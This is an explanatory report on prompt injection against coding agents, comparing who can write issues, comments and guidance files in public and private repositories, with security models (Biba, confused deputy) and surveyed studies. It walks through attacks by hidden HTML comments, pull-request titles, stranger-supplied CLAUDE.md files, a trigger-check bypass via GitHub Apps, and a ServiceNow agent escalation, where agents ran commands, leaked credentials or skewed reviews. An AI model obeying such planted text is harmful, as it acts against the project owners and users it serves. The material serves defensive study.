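# Who can write what a coding agent reads: private corporate repositories compared with public open-source projects

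## What does it mean to trust what a coding agent reads?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project and its list of open tasks, then uses tools to run commands, edit code and post comments. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes how such agents now sort bug reports, review proposed changes and carry out whole tasks on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Other people wrote most of what the agent reads. Some of them work for the project's owner, while others are customers, volunteers or strangers, and a sentence from any of them can change what the agent does next.

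Anyone with an account can submit text to a public open-source project, while a company normally keeps its own code where outsiders cannot see it. If the company assumes that everything in its private repository is safe for an agent to act on, it is treating privacy as a trusted input boundary, meaning a line inside which nobody checks each item before the agent uses it. Whether privacy can serve as that boundary depends on a distinction between reading and writing that computer security researchers worked out in the 1970s.

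### Where the text comes from

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. An issue is a numbered thread in which someone reports a fault or asks for a change. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of edits into the project. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, where outsiders commonly prepare their pull requests. A comment is a message under an issue or a pull request. A ticket tracker, such as Jira, is a separate program in which many companies keep their requests and fault reports. Here, "ticket" means either an entry in such a tracker or an issue. Each repository's visibility setting determines who can read it: everyone (public), everyone in the company (internal), or named people and teams (private).

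Suppose an engineer at a payroll company asks an agent to fix a ticket about payslips showing the wrong date. The model works from its context, the text available to it at that moment. At first, this contains the engineer's request and standing instructions from the agent's maker. The agent then fetches the ticket's title, description and comments. It opens the source files that seem relevant, and often a file of guidance that the team keeps for agents. It may follow a link to an older ticket, look up a library's documentation, run the tests and read the error messages. By the time it edits any code, its context may contain text written by a dozen people, and the engineer may have read little of it.

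The agent also tends to see more than the engineer does. Nakibly and Babo note that most agents receive the raw text of an issue, including passages that GitHub's web page does not display. A maintainer skims past an off-topic remark from an unknown account, but most agents give equal weight to every comment and description, according to *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, an article from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next.

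### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text, placed in material that an agent reads, that the agent follows as an instruction. In its indirect form, the attacker has no access to the AI system and writes something that the system will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter supplies the CV as data, but the model follows the hidden line as an instruction.

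Prompt injection resembles an older fault called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can fix this completely with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent, because it receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers add labels to mark the user's request or the output of a tool, but these labels are just more tokens in the sequence. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

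A formal result supports this. A model first converts every token into a list of numbers, using the same conversion for instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in this design unless something enforces a separation between the two. The theorem rules out a guarantee from the model alone but leaves open what a designer can achieve with controls around the model.

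Researchers can partly measure how models tell one speaker from another. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text, such as user, tool output or its own reasoning. They trained the classifiers on identical web text inside different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only from the labels. In a test on a conversation about gardening, passages in the style of one role scored 85% for that role under the correct label, 83% with no labels, and 85% under the label of a different role. The model was assigning roles by the style of the text rather than its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

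Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result then recorded on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, covered in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), show few failures when the attack comes directly through chat and more when it comes through tools and outside content, as a ticket does. Benchmark scores may also overstate a model's resistance. Ye and colleagues point to earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks approached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect scores. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that labels, delimiters and written warnings are worth having but create no hard security boundary. They make it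 less likely that the agent obeys the wrong person, and a company that wants more than that has to look at where the text came from.

### Who may read, and who wrote

Visibility settings deal with confidentiality, which concerns who may see information, and do not record where text came from. Integrity here means how far a text's origin justifies acting on it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reduces confidentiality to the question "who may observe this data?" and integrity to "what sources influenced this data?"

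Bell and LaPadula wrote the classic treatment of confidentiality, *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), at MITRE, a research contractor to the US Air Force. They defined a security compromise as unauthorised access to information. Their model gives every user and file a level, and NRL Report 8489, a survey by Carl Landwehr of the US Naval Research Laboratory, condenses it into two rules, "No read up" and "No write down". The first stops a clerk from opening a top-secret file. The second stops a general, or a rogue program running on the general's behalf, from copying the contents into a file that the clerk can open. Neither rule stops the clerk from adding a page to the top-secret file, because doing so reveals no secrets.

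Kenneth Biba addressed that gap in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His example is a database of interstate transport routes, which many ordinary programs need to read and which must be accurate for military logistics in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it, and a single security level can't express both requirements. Biba therefore gave users, programs and files a second level, for integrity, and reversed the rules for that level. In the table, *s* is the person or program, *o* is the file, *sl* is the secrecy level and *il* is the integrity level.

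| | Bell–LaPadula (confidentiality) | Biba's strict policy (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| *s* may read *o* only if | *sl(o)* ≤ *sl(s)* | *il(s)* ≤ *il(o)* |
| *s* may write to *o* only if | *sl(s)* ≤ *sl(o)* | *il(o)* ≤ *il(s)* |

The payroll company's repository is private, and twelve engineers can read it. The company's website has a complaint form, and each complaint opens a ticket in that repository. Suppose the customer has level 0 on both scales and the repository has level 1. A customer who tries to read the code fails the Bell–LaPadula test, since 1 is not ≤ 0, so the code stays secret. When the same customer submits a complaint, the Bell–LaPadula writing rule allows it (0 ≤ 1) but Biba's forbids it (1 is not ≤ 0). The form accepts the complaint anyway, so the repository protects confidentiality but not integrity, and the agent that picks up the ticket will read text from someone who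 has no access to the repository. According to a lecture in Purdue University's *Integrity* course material, people can't leak a secret without first reading it, but they can introduce bad information without reading anything.

Biba's own report gives a respectable argument for treating secrecy and integrity as one kind of trust, but it concerns people with clearance. Biba reasons in a footnote that someone trusted not to divulge information is unlikely to sabotage it, and adds in the main text that dividing a person's trustworthiness into two parts is not very practical. If only trusted engineers could put text into a private repository, privacy would be a fair stand-in for integrity. GitHub's filter for agents makes roughly this assumption when it rates all items in private repositories as approved. But text from customers without clearance also gets into private repositories, and Biba's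 footnote does not apply to them.

Biba also considered what should happen to a program that reads doubtful material, and the options carry over to agents surprisingly well. The strict policy would forbid an agent with the engineers' authority to open the customer's ticket at all, which is safe and useless. Under a second policy, the low-water mark, the agent may read the ticket, but its own level then falls to the lower of the two:

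*il′(s)* = min(*il(s)*, *il(o)*)

From then on it may change only things at or below the new level. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this rule to language models, so a model that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise an action that requires high integrity. Biba acknowledged that because the level can only go down, a program can lock itself out of its own work and recover only by restarting. After reading one customer complaint, the payroll agent would lose permission to edit the code that the complaint is about.

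Biba's third option, the ring policy, lets a program read anything and keep its integrity level, provided the program validates what it reads. An agent that reads every ticket and keeps all its permissions is in effect running under this policy. The language model must then validate the tickets, and it has no reliable way to do so.

### The confused deputy

The resulting harm gets its name from a much older incident, described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). At the timesharing company Tymshare, users could give a compiler, a program that translates code, the name of a file for its debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating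 system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did and used that right on the user's behalf. According to Hardy, the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the operators, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it has more authority than the person directing it and uses that authority on the person's behalf.

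A coding agent closely fits this description. Nakibly and Babo find that agents on GitHub often have a command line, access to stored secrets, or a token that can write to the repository, and that they read text by people who have none of these. Hardy's remedy was to make the compiler present a specific permission with each request, one for the statistics file and another for the user's output. This works because the compiler's own code fixes which write serves which purpose. With an agent, a stranger's text can change the purpose, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". David C's article, drawing on an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, advises that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This is nearly the same as the low-water mark policy of half a century ago.

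### Whose words are they?

Applying any rule of this kind requires knowing who the party is, but platforms show which account posted an item, which may not identify who wrote it. GitHub displays this account of record next to each item, along with an author association, a label for the account's relation to the repository, such as owner, member or none. The account of record often belongs to the original author, the person who composed the words. The two differ when an engineer pastes a customer's email into a ticket, or when a sync connector (software that copies tickets or messages from one system into another) posts a stranger's complaint under its own account.

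Nakibly and Babo found the opposite case while searching GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. Many projects have templates that fill in part of a new issue or pull request before the contributor types anything, so the contributor's account appears above words that the maintainers wrote. If Nakibly and Babo had not checked for text from each project's templates, they would have named the wrong author for 60% of the findings that their classifiers had confirmed. That figure covers one kind of text on public GitHub and is weak evidence about company repositories, but it shows that the account can be a poor guide to who wrote the text. Biba had already noted in 1977 that protection against indirect sabotage requires knowing, at each access, both the "ultimate source" of the information and the path it took.

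### Three questions for any setting

Who can write the text? The answer should name original authors and include everyone whose words other people or programs carry in.

Who is at risk from malicious text depends on whose agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo contrast a public project's README, its introductory page, with its issues. Maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, so a malicious README endangers visitors. Anyone can write an issue, and the maintainers' own agents read it, so a malicious issue endangers the project.

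The danger of a planted instruction also depends on what the agent can reach. An instruction can do little through an agent that only labels tickets, but it is far more dangerous if the agent has a command line, a token for other repositories and an open network connection. In the payroll company's case, a customer writes the ticket through a web form, the company's own agent reads it, and that agent can reach whatever the engineers' token unlocks.

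## Who can write what an agent reads in a public project?

Anyone with a GitHub account can submit text to a public project, but accounts have different permissions, and many projects use these to decide whose requests an agent should act on. A stranger's text can still reach an agent if a maintainer starts the agent on a thread where the stranger has posted, or if the agent loads a file with the stranger's text as if the owner had written it.

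### What each kind of writer can do

| Writer | Text the writer can put in front of an agent | Power to start an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account with no history in the project | Issues, comments and pull requests from a fork, with their titles, branch names and commit messages | Only where the project lets strangers do so |
| Returning contributor | The same, plus any files that maintainers have merged | Much the same, with fewer approval steps |
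| Collaborator with commit rights | The same, plus files placed directly in the project and changes to other people's issues | Usually |
| Owner | Everything, including the agent's standing instructions and the templates for new issues | Always, and the owner decides who else has it |

A pull request from a fork includes files as well as a description. An agent that reviews the pull request reads those files before a maintainer merges them into the project. After the merge, every later agent finds them among the project's own files.

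By default, GitHub requires a maintainer to approve automated runs on a pull request from a fork until the project has merged something by that contributor, so one accepted typo fix can end the check. GitHub's "contributor" label is imprecise. Nakibly and Babo note that it includes organisation members who keep their membership private, and they had to search commit histories to tell project leads from occasional helpers.

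An attacker can earn commit rights, a much larger step that lets them change a project's files directly. The best-known case is xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. From 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan sent the project useful patches, and the maintainer eventually gave it commit rights and a share in preparing releases. In early 2024, the account used that position to plant a backdoor in two releases that could have let an attacker run commands on some servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 while investigating slow logins, before it had reached most stable Linux systems. The attack involved no AI agent, but an account in that position could have changed any file that an agent reads, and anyone checking its role in the project would have found nothing wrong.

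### Starting an agent and being read by one

Many projects run their agents through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a list of steps, called a workflow, when an event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. A workflow can call ready-made components, called actions. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 30,300 workflow files on GitHub in September 2026 that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

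In some workflows, a stranger who opens an issue both starts the agent and supplies the text it reads. In others, only a maintainer can start the agent, but it then also reads strangers' comments in the thread. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these direct and indirect triggering. With indirect triggering, the project has checked whether the maintainer may give the agent orders, but not anyone else in the thread.

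Reading the thread before starting the agent only partly protects a maintainer. Fendley and colleagues describe two ways a stranger can still get instructions to the agent unseen. The stranger can put them in text that the web page does not show, or post something harmless, wait for the maintainer to start the agent, and change the text before the agent fetches it.

Few ready-made actions check who starts the agent. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions and found that only 21 let a project specify which accounts may start them. Among the ten most widely used, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's had such a control. Projects that use the other eight have to write their own check.

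Wang and colleagues built a program that traces text through a workflow without running it, and applied it to 13,392 workflows that use these actions. In 881 of them, the program found a path by which text that an outsider can write could reach an agent, or reach a later command through a model's answer. An effective check on the user blocked the path in 362 of these. The program reported the remaining 519, and the researchers confirmed by hand that an outsider could exploit 496 of them. In 86.5% of the confirmed cases, the outsider's text was the title or body of an issue, which any account can write.

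One example was in the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A workflow gave the agent the title and body of each new issue and asked it to choose labels. A setting let any user start the workflow. A later step inserted the agent's answer into a command that changed the issue. Wang and colleagues found this pattern, in which an ordinary script acts on what the model wrote, in 84.5% of the confirmed cases. Removing a model's tools therefore does not make a workflow safe if the next step uses the model's answer without checking it.

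Fendley and colleagues went beyond tracing by testing attacks. Their program copies a project into a test repository with fake secrets, runs the workflow there and revises its attack until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. They report that an outsider could hijack 4,174 workflows from a collection of 112,568. The two totals are hard to compare because the samples and tests differ. Both measure how many projects are exposed, not how many have been attacked.

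One of the paper's authors, the security engineer Aonan Guan, had already used the name "Comment and Control" in April 2026 for attacks on three commercial products. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University planted instructions in these places:

- the title of a pull request, for Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review
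- an issue and its comments, for Google's Gemini CLI Action
- a hidden passage in an issue, for GitHub's Copilot Agent

All three agents ran commands for the attacker and exposed credentials through GitHub, for example in a published security finding. The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically when the attacker's text arrived, but Copilot started only after someone in the project assigned the issue to it.

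The fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had blocked one tool but left its agent with more access than a reviewer needs, and that Google had added warnings to the model's instructions but left its agent's tools unchanged. GitHub classified the problem as a known design limitation. The companies paid Guan bounties, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of them published a security advisory, which left users of older versions unaware of the risk.

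### A check that accepted the wrong accounts

Anthropic's Claude Code Action checked who was starting it and, by default, required users to have write access to the repository. In January 2026, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security found that the check also accepted any GitHub App, which is a program that acts on GitHub through its own account (RyotaK, 2026, *Poisoning Claude Code*).

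An attacker could exploit the exception for apps because an app, like a person, can open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. The attacker could register an app, use it to open an issue in someone else's project, and start an agent that was supposed to act only on requests from trusted users. The exception had looked reasonable because administrators choose which apps to install in their repositories.

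RyotaK showed that the agent could then disclose credentials, which an attacker could exchange for a token with write access to the project's code, issues and workflows. The Claude Code Action's own repository ran a similar workflow. Someone who took over that repository could have altered the action and, through it, the projects that depend on it. One of the action's two modes already checked that the account belonged to a person. Anthropic added the same check to the other mode four days after receiving the report.

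RyotaK also reported a setting that let any user start the agent. Anthropic described the setting as risky in its documentation but used it in an example workflow for sorting new issues, which many projects copied. A stranger could use such a workflow to attack a second one that accepted only trusted users. The stranger would open an issue that made the first agent disclose a token that could edit issues. The stranger would then wait for a trusted user to open an issue addressed to the second agent, and rewrite it before that agent read it. The issue would still carry the trusted user's name, so a check of the issue's author would pass even though the stranger had written the text.

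Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the agent was triggered. The action also no longer publishes a summary of each run by default, because the summary could leak secrets. RyotaK has reported around 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, and advises against letting everyone start the agent even after these fixes.

A similar workflow led to an attack on Cline, an open-source coding tool that added an agent to sort its issues in December 2025. In *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan describes how the workflow let anyone with a GitHub account compromise Cline's official releases until 9 February 2026. RyotaK reports that attackers exploited a misconfiguration of this kind at Cline on 17 February, the day an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool appeared.

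### A stranger's file with the owner's authority

A team's guidance file for its agents has a fixed name, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent or AGENTS.md for OpenAI's. When an agent reviews a pull request, the workflow usually starts by copying the proposed version of the project onto the machine where the agent runs. If the pull request adds a guidance file, the agent loads it before starting the review and treats it as the owner's instructions. No maintainer has merged the file, and its author may have no role in the project.

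To test how much difference this makes, Isbarov and colleagues used software that creates a temporary repository on GitHub, installs a real workflow, submits the attack as an outsider would and checks the result. They tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each five times. They also ran 69 attack routes both on GitHub and in three simulators. Fourteen worked on GitHub, and the best simulator missed ten of those.

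The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded against each model, out of those that applied to it.

| Model | Text of a pull request or issue | Guidance file in an unmerged pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
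| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Most of these models ignored a stranger's instructions in a pull request's description, but seven of the nine followed them in a guidance file. Isbarov and colleagues tested those seven models in 14 comparisons that delivered the same instructions by both routes. In ten, the file worked where the description failed, so the wording did not cause the difference. A model can learn to ignore instructions in a pull request's description, but it cannot detect that a stranger wrote the guidance file, because its own software presents the file as the owner's.

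Some of the attacks were meant to steal credentials, and another was meant to influence the agent's judgement. Its pull request contained code with a security weakness and a guidance file that narrowed what the agent should look for. Claude reported the weakness only when the file was absent. This kind of attack doesn't require tools or secrets, and the maintainer sees only a favourable review.

The route also exists outside GitHub. Both guidance-file attacks that the researchers tried against Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other code-hosting sites, succeeded in all five runs. Putting the same instructions in a pull request's description failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the attack stole a token in all five runs. Results from one platform may therefore not hold on another.

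Isbarov and colleagues then tested several defences against nine attacks that arrive by pull request, all of which succeeded when there was no defence. Six still worked after they stopped the workflow from saving its GitHub credentials on the machine, a one-line change that did not interfere with any of five ordinary review tasks. Three worked when all Markdown files, the format of the guidance files, were removed, and none worked when the workflow accepted only authors on a trusted list. But the list denies newcomers the automatic review, and the test included no attack by a trusted author, like the one on xz. The list also doesn't protect against a malicious guidance file that a maintainer has already merged.

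These results apply to projects where the agent starts without anyone's approval. Where a maintainer must approve a run, the attacks can proceed only if the maintainer approves it. For Google's agent, the researchers also changed the workflow's trigger so that pull requests from forks could access the project's secrets. Some projects use this configuration and others avoid it. With only five runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

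### A census of hidden text

To find out what people post, Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million items. They added roughly 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to reach back to August 2025 and to include comments. They also examined the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

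The researchers searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments, which remain in the raw text but do not appear on the web page. After they filtered out routine markers left by software, 4.9 million items still contained HTML comments. A language model picked out 34,448 that might address an AI agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141 of those. Removing text that came from the projects' own templates left 5,251 items. The researchers read each one and accepted 2,281, or about 16 per million searched.

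The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of those 5,251 items as attacks, but the human reviewers agreed on only 32. They found another 11 attacks among the items the model had classed as attempts to influence an agent's writing. Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, whoever wrote it. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents and harmless probes openly labelled as tests.

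Attacks made up 43 of the 2,281 findings, or about one attack in every 3.3 million items. The largest group, with 1,519 findings, involved projects coordinating their own agents, for example with a marker that an agent uses to claim a task so that others leave it alone. Another 374 influenced what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews. The remaining 345 were restrictions on agents, requests that they identify themselves, or traps for them.

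Attackers may start to target the coordination markers, since anyone who can comment can type the same characters. The rate of these markers grew fivefold between June and September 2026. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attack that copied a project's real markers, and they did not test whether the agents verify who posted them.

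### Who wrote the attacks, and against whom

Nakibly and Babo compared the findings with GitHub's author associations:

| Author's association with the project | Coordination | Influence on writing | Restrictions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, member or collaborator | 1,135 | 132 | 146 | 6 |
| Contributor | 299 | 181 | 150 | 0 |
| None | 3 | 29 | 34 | 29 |
| The project's own bot or app | 53 | – | – | – |
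| Deleted or unavailable | 29 | 32 | 15 | 8 |

Insiders wrote almost all of the coordination markers, while strangers posted most of the attacks. Six attacks came from insiders, but an attack posted from an owner's account need not target the owner's project. One account filed eleven attacks in its own repositories as bait for the agents of anyone who came to work on them. Seven of those now count as deleted. Of the 30 attacks not posted from the repository owner's account, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and the other came from an account that its author has since deleted.

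These strangers were rarely new to GitHub. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still exists, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time, and only two were less than a month old. A rule against new accounts would have stopped very few attacks. One attacker did not have to post on GitHub at all. A small Discord game bot files its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, which the owner's coding agent then carries out, and one user submitted a request with a hidden backdoor that would reward that user.

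The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 (56%) addressed a particular agent that the project runs: 17 targeted an agent that sorts issues, five an agent in the automated build and test system, and two a code reviewer. Nineteen (44%) were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine (21%) named the agent's internal tools or output fields, which suggests that the attackers had first read the project's workflow files. Anyone can read these files in a public project.

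The attackers tried to steal secrets in 19 cases, to make the agent do something else for their benefit in 16, and to dictate its verdict in eight, for instance by having it pass an issue through a security gate. Some of the attackers were probably security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo still count those as attacks, because such a service can receive a real secret.

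When the researchers checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, one had new text and eight were gone. The bait account had itself deleted seven of those eight. Of the projects under attack, only Microsoft's Wassette had removed the text. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but an agent that searches old issues can still read the text of a closed one.

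An attack in a README endangers visitors instead of the project. Only 107 of the two million repositories had hidden text for AI agents in the README, and only four of those contained attacks. There were two different attacks, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. One, added by the project's own lead developer, tried to make a visitor's agent buy a cryptocurrency token. The other told agents to carry out a long series of commands without asking the user. The researchers also found no attacks in 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories. To attack through a README, someone usually has to control the project and be willing to harm its users.

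### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra). Each model played the kind of agent the attack addressed and received imitation tools, so the researchers could record its commands without running them. They presented every item once with its HTML comments and once without. An attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the planted action with the comments but not without them.

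GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, complied with eight attacks (19%), one of them only in part. The other four models complied with none. Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents that sort issues. Luna followed four of the eight attacks meant to dictate a verdict and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. Small, fast models like Luna are a natural choice for agents that run on every new issue, and those agents are the most exposed to attack.

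The models that resisted the hidden text often failed to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items with hidden text, and Sonnet 5.5 returned none to 16. Without the hidden text, those figures fell to six and four. A stranger who can't redirect such an agent may still be able to stop it from handling an issue.

When the HTML comments were removed, no model carried out a planted action. GitHub already removes them before its own Copilot cloud agent reads a thread. Removing all HTML comments also deletes the markers that projects use to coordinate their agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what members and the project's own bots write. Removing hidden text does not protect against visible text, such as the pull request title that Guan used against Anthropic's agent.

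The replay is only a rough guide to how often the attacks would succeed. Each model gave a single response, so the researchers judged multi-step attacks on the first step alone. They also wrote their own instructions for the agents, and the real projects' instructions and safeguards may be stronger or weaker.

The census gives a lower bound. It leaves out all visible text, along with commit messages, code and guidance files, so it would miss the route that worked best in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues. It also undercounts comments, because GH Archive now holds only a small share of GitHub's activity. The researchers do not list Cline's repository, where an attack did cause damage.

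The census covers only public repositories, so it gives no attack rate for private ones. The workflow surveys by Wang and colleagues and Fendley and colleagues don't give one either, because they count weaknesses rather than attacks. A company can't simply apply the public rate to its own repositories, because at least 29 of the 43 attacks came from accounts with no association with the project, and such accounts can't open issues in a private repository.

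## Who inside a company can write to its private repositories?

Everyone who writes directly in a private repository has an account that somebody at the company approved, but this group can be very large. Usually, far more people can open an issue or post a comment than can change the code, and an agent may read text from all of them.

### What each role allows

A company on GitHub keeps its repositories in an organisation, a shared account whose members are usually its staff. Each person has one of five roles in a repository, from lowest to highest: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain or Admin. Packt's *Role-based access*, a chapter in a handbook on GitHub, warns that "the read role can do more than just read". According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, a person with Read can write in several ways, including opening issues, joining discussions, reviewing pull requests and sending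 a pull request from a fork.

On GitLab, which companies can also run on their own servers, a Guest in a private project can create issues and comment on them but can't see the code, according to GitLab's *Roles and permissions*. Biba's integrity rules address this gap between what someone can read and what they can write.

The table gives the lowest standard role that allows each action in a private repository. GitLab calls a pull request a merge request.

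| Action | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Open an issue or comment on one | Read | Guest |
| See the code | Read | Planner |
| Propose a change to the code | Read, from a fork | Developer, or a lower role above Guest if the project accepts outside contributions |
| Push to an unprotected branch | Write | Developer |
| Edit someone else's comment | Write | Maintainer |

As the last row shows, anyone who can push code to a GitHub repository can also rewrite a colleague's comment. The comment stays under the colleague's name, so the name doesn't reliably show who wrote the text. Editing a wiki, the documentation pages attached to a project, requires Write access in a private repository but only Read access in a public one.

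### Counting the writers

An organisation's base permission is the role every member automatically gets in its repositories. GitHub's *Setting base permissions for an organization* gives the default as Read on the organisation's public repositories only. A 2021 version of the page gave it as Read on the organisation's repositories, without mentioning "public", so an older organisation may have a broader setting than a new one. Every member has at least Read on internal repositories, even if the base permission is none.

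The Open Source Security Foundation's configuration rule *default_repository_permission_is_not_none* rates any default repository permission other than "none" as a high-severity problem and recommends granting access on demand. The stated reason is that members can see the contents of new repositories. The rule does not mention that the same setting also lets members write issues in those repositories.

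Suppose a company has 2,000 staff and 150 contractors, all with GitHub accounts, and sets Read as the base permission for all its repositories. Twelve engineers with Write maintain its billing repository. Five administrators own the organisation, which gives them Admin in every repository. Of the contractors, 100 are ordinary members. The other 50 are outside collaborators, who are not members and have access only to particular repositories. Four of them work on billing, three with Write and one with Read.

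| Group | People | Can push to billing | Can write issues and comments there | The same, if the base permission is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing engineers | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Organisation owners | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All other staff | 1,983 | 0 | 1,983 | 0 |
| Contractors who are members | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Outside collaborators on billing, with Write | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Outside collaborator on billing, with Read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
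| Other outside collaborators | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2,150** | **20** | **2,104** | **21** |

Twenty people can push to the repository, while 2,104 can write text that its agent may read. Changing the base permission to "none" cuts the larger number to 21, but has no effect if the repository is internal instead of private.

These totals are upper limits. An agent that works only on tickets assigned to it will read a small share of what 2,104 people could write, and the company may allow only the billing engineers to start it. But, as with indirect triggering in public projects, the thread may still contain comments from people who aren't allowed to start the agent.

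People with only read access may also be able to submit files that an agent will read. If the company allows forks of the repository and runs a reviewing agent on pull requests from them, any of the 2,104 could include a guidance file in a pull request. This method worked best in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues.

### Colleagues in other teams

Most of the 2,104 are staff who have nothing to do with billing, and few of them will want to harm it, but they could still misdirect its agent by accident. For example, if several teams leave coordination notes for their agents, as some public projects do, one team's agent could read and follow a note meant for another team's agent.

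A demonstration on a different kind of software shows what a hostile colleague could do. ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal tickets, and it offers AI agents that work on those tickets. Aaron Costello, formerly chief of security research at AppOmni, tested whether a user with few permissions could steer an agent working for an administrator. The Hacker News (2025) reported the results in November.

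Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One sorts incident tickets, and the other can read, create and change records, including tickets. Costello created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and used that account to file a ticket with planted instructions in its description. When the administrator started the sorting agent, it read the ticket and passed work to the more powerful agent. The second agent opened a ticket the ordinary user had no right to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

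In other tests, an agent gave the attacker's account the administrator role or sent data out by email. Unless the company configures them otherwise, ServiceNow's agents run with the permissions of whoever starts them, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. Other defaults also helped the attack, because agents published to the same chat channel automatically join one team, and each can find and call on the others.

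ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello recommends that a person approve each action by a powerful tool, since these attacks succeed only when the tools run without supervision. Putting agents with different duties in separate teams would limit the damage but not prevent the injection. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents. Its individual demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but it doesn't report how often the attack succeeds.

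ServiceNow's agents handle tickets, not code, but coding agents can have the same arrangement of permissions. This happens whenever an engineer with Write access starts an agent on an issue that a colleague with Read access wrote, and the agent uses the engineer's access.

### Contractors and suppliers' staff

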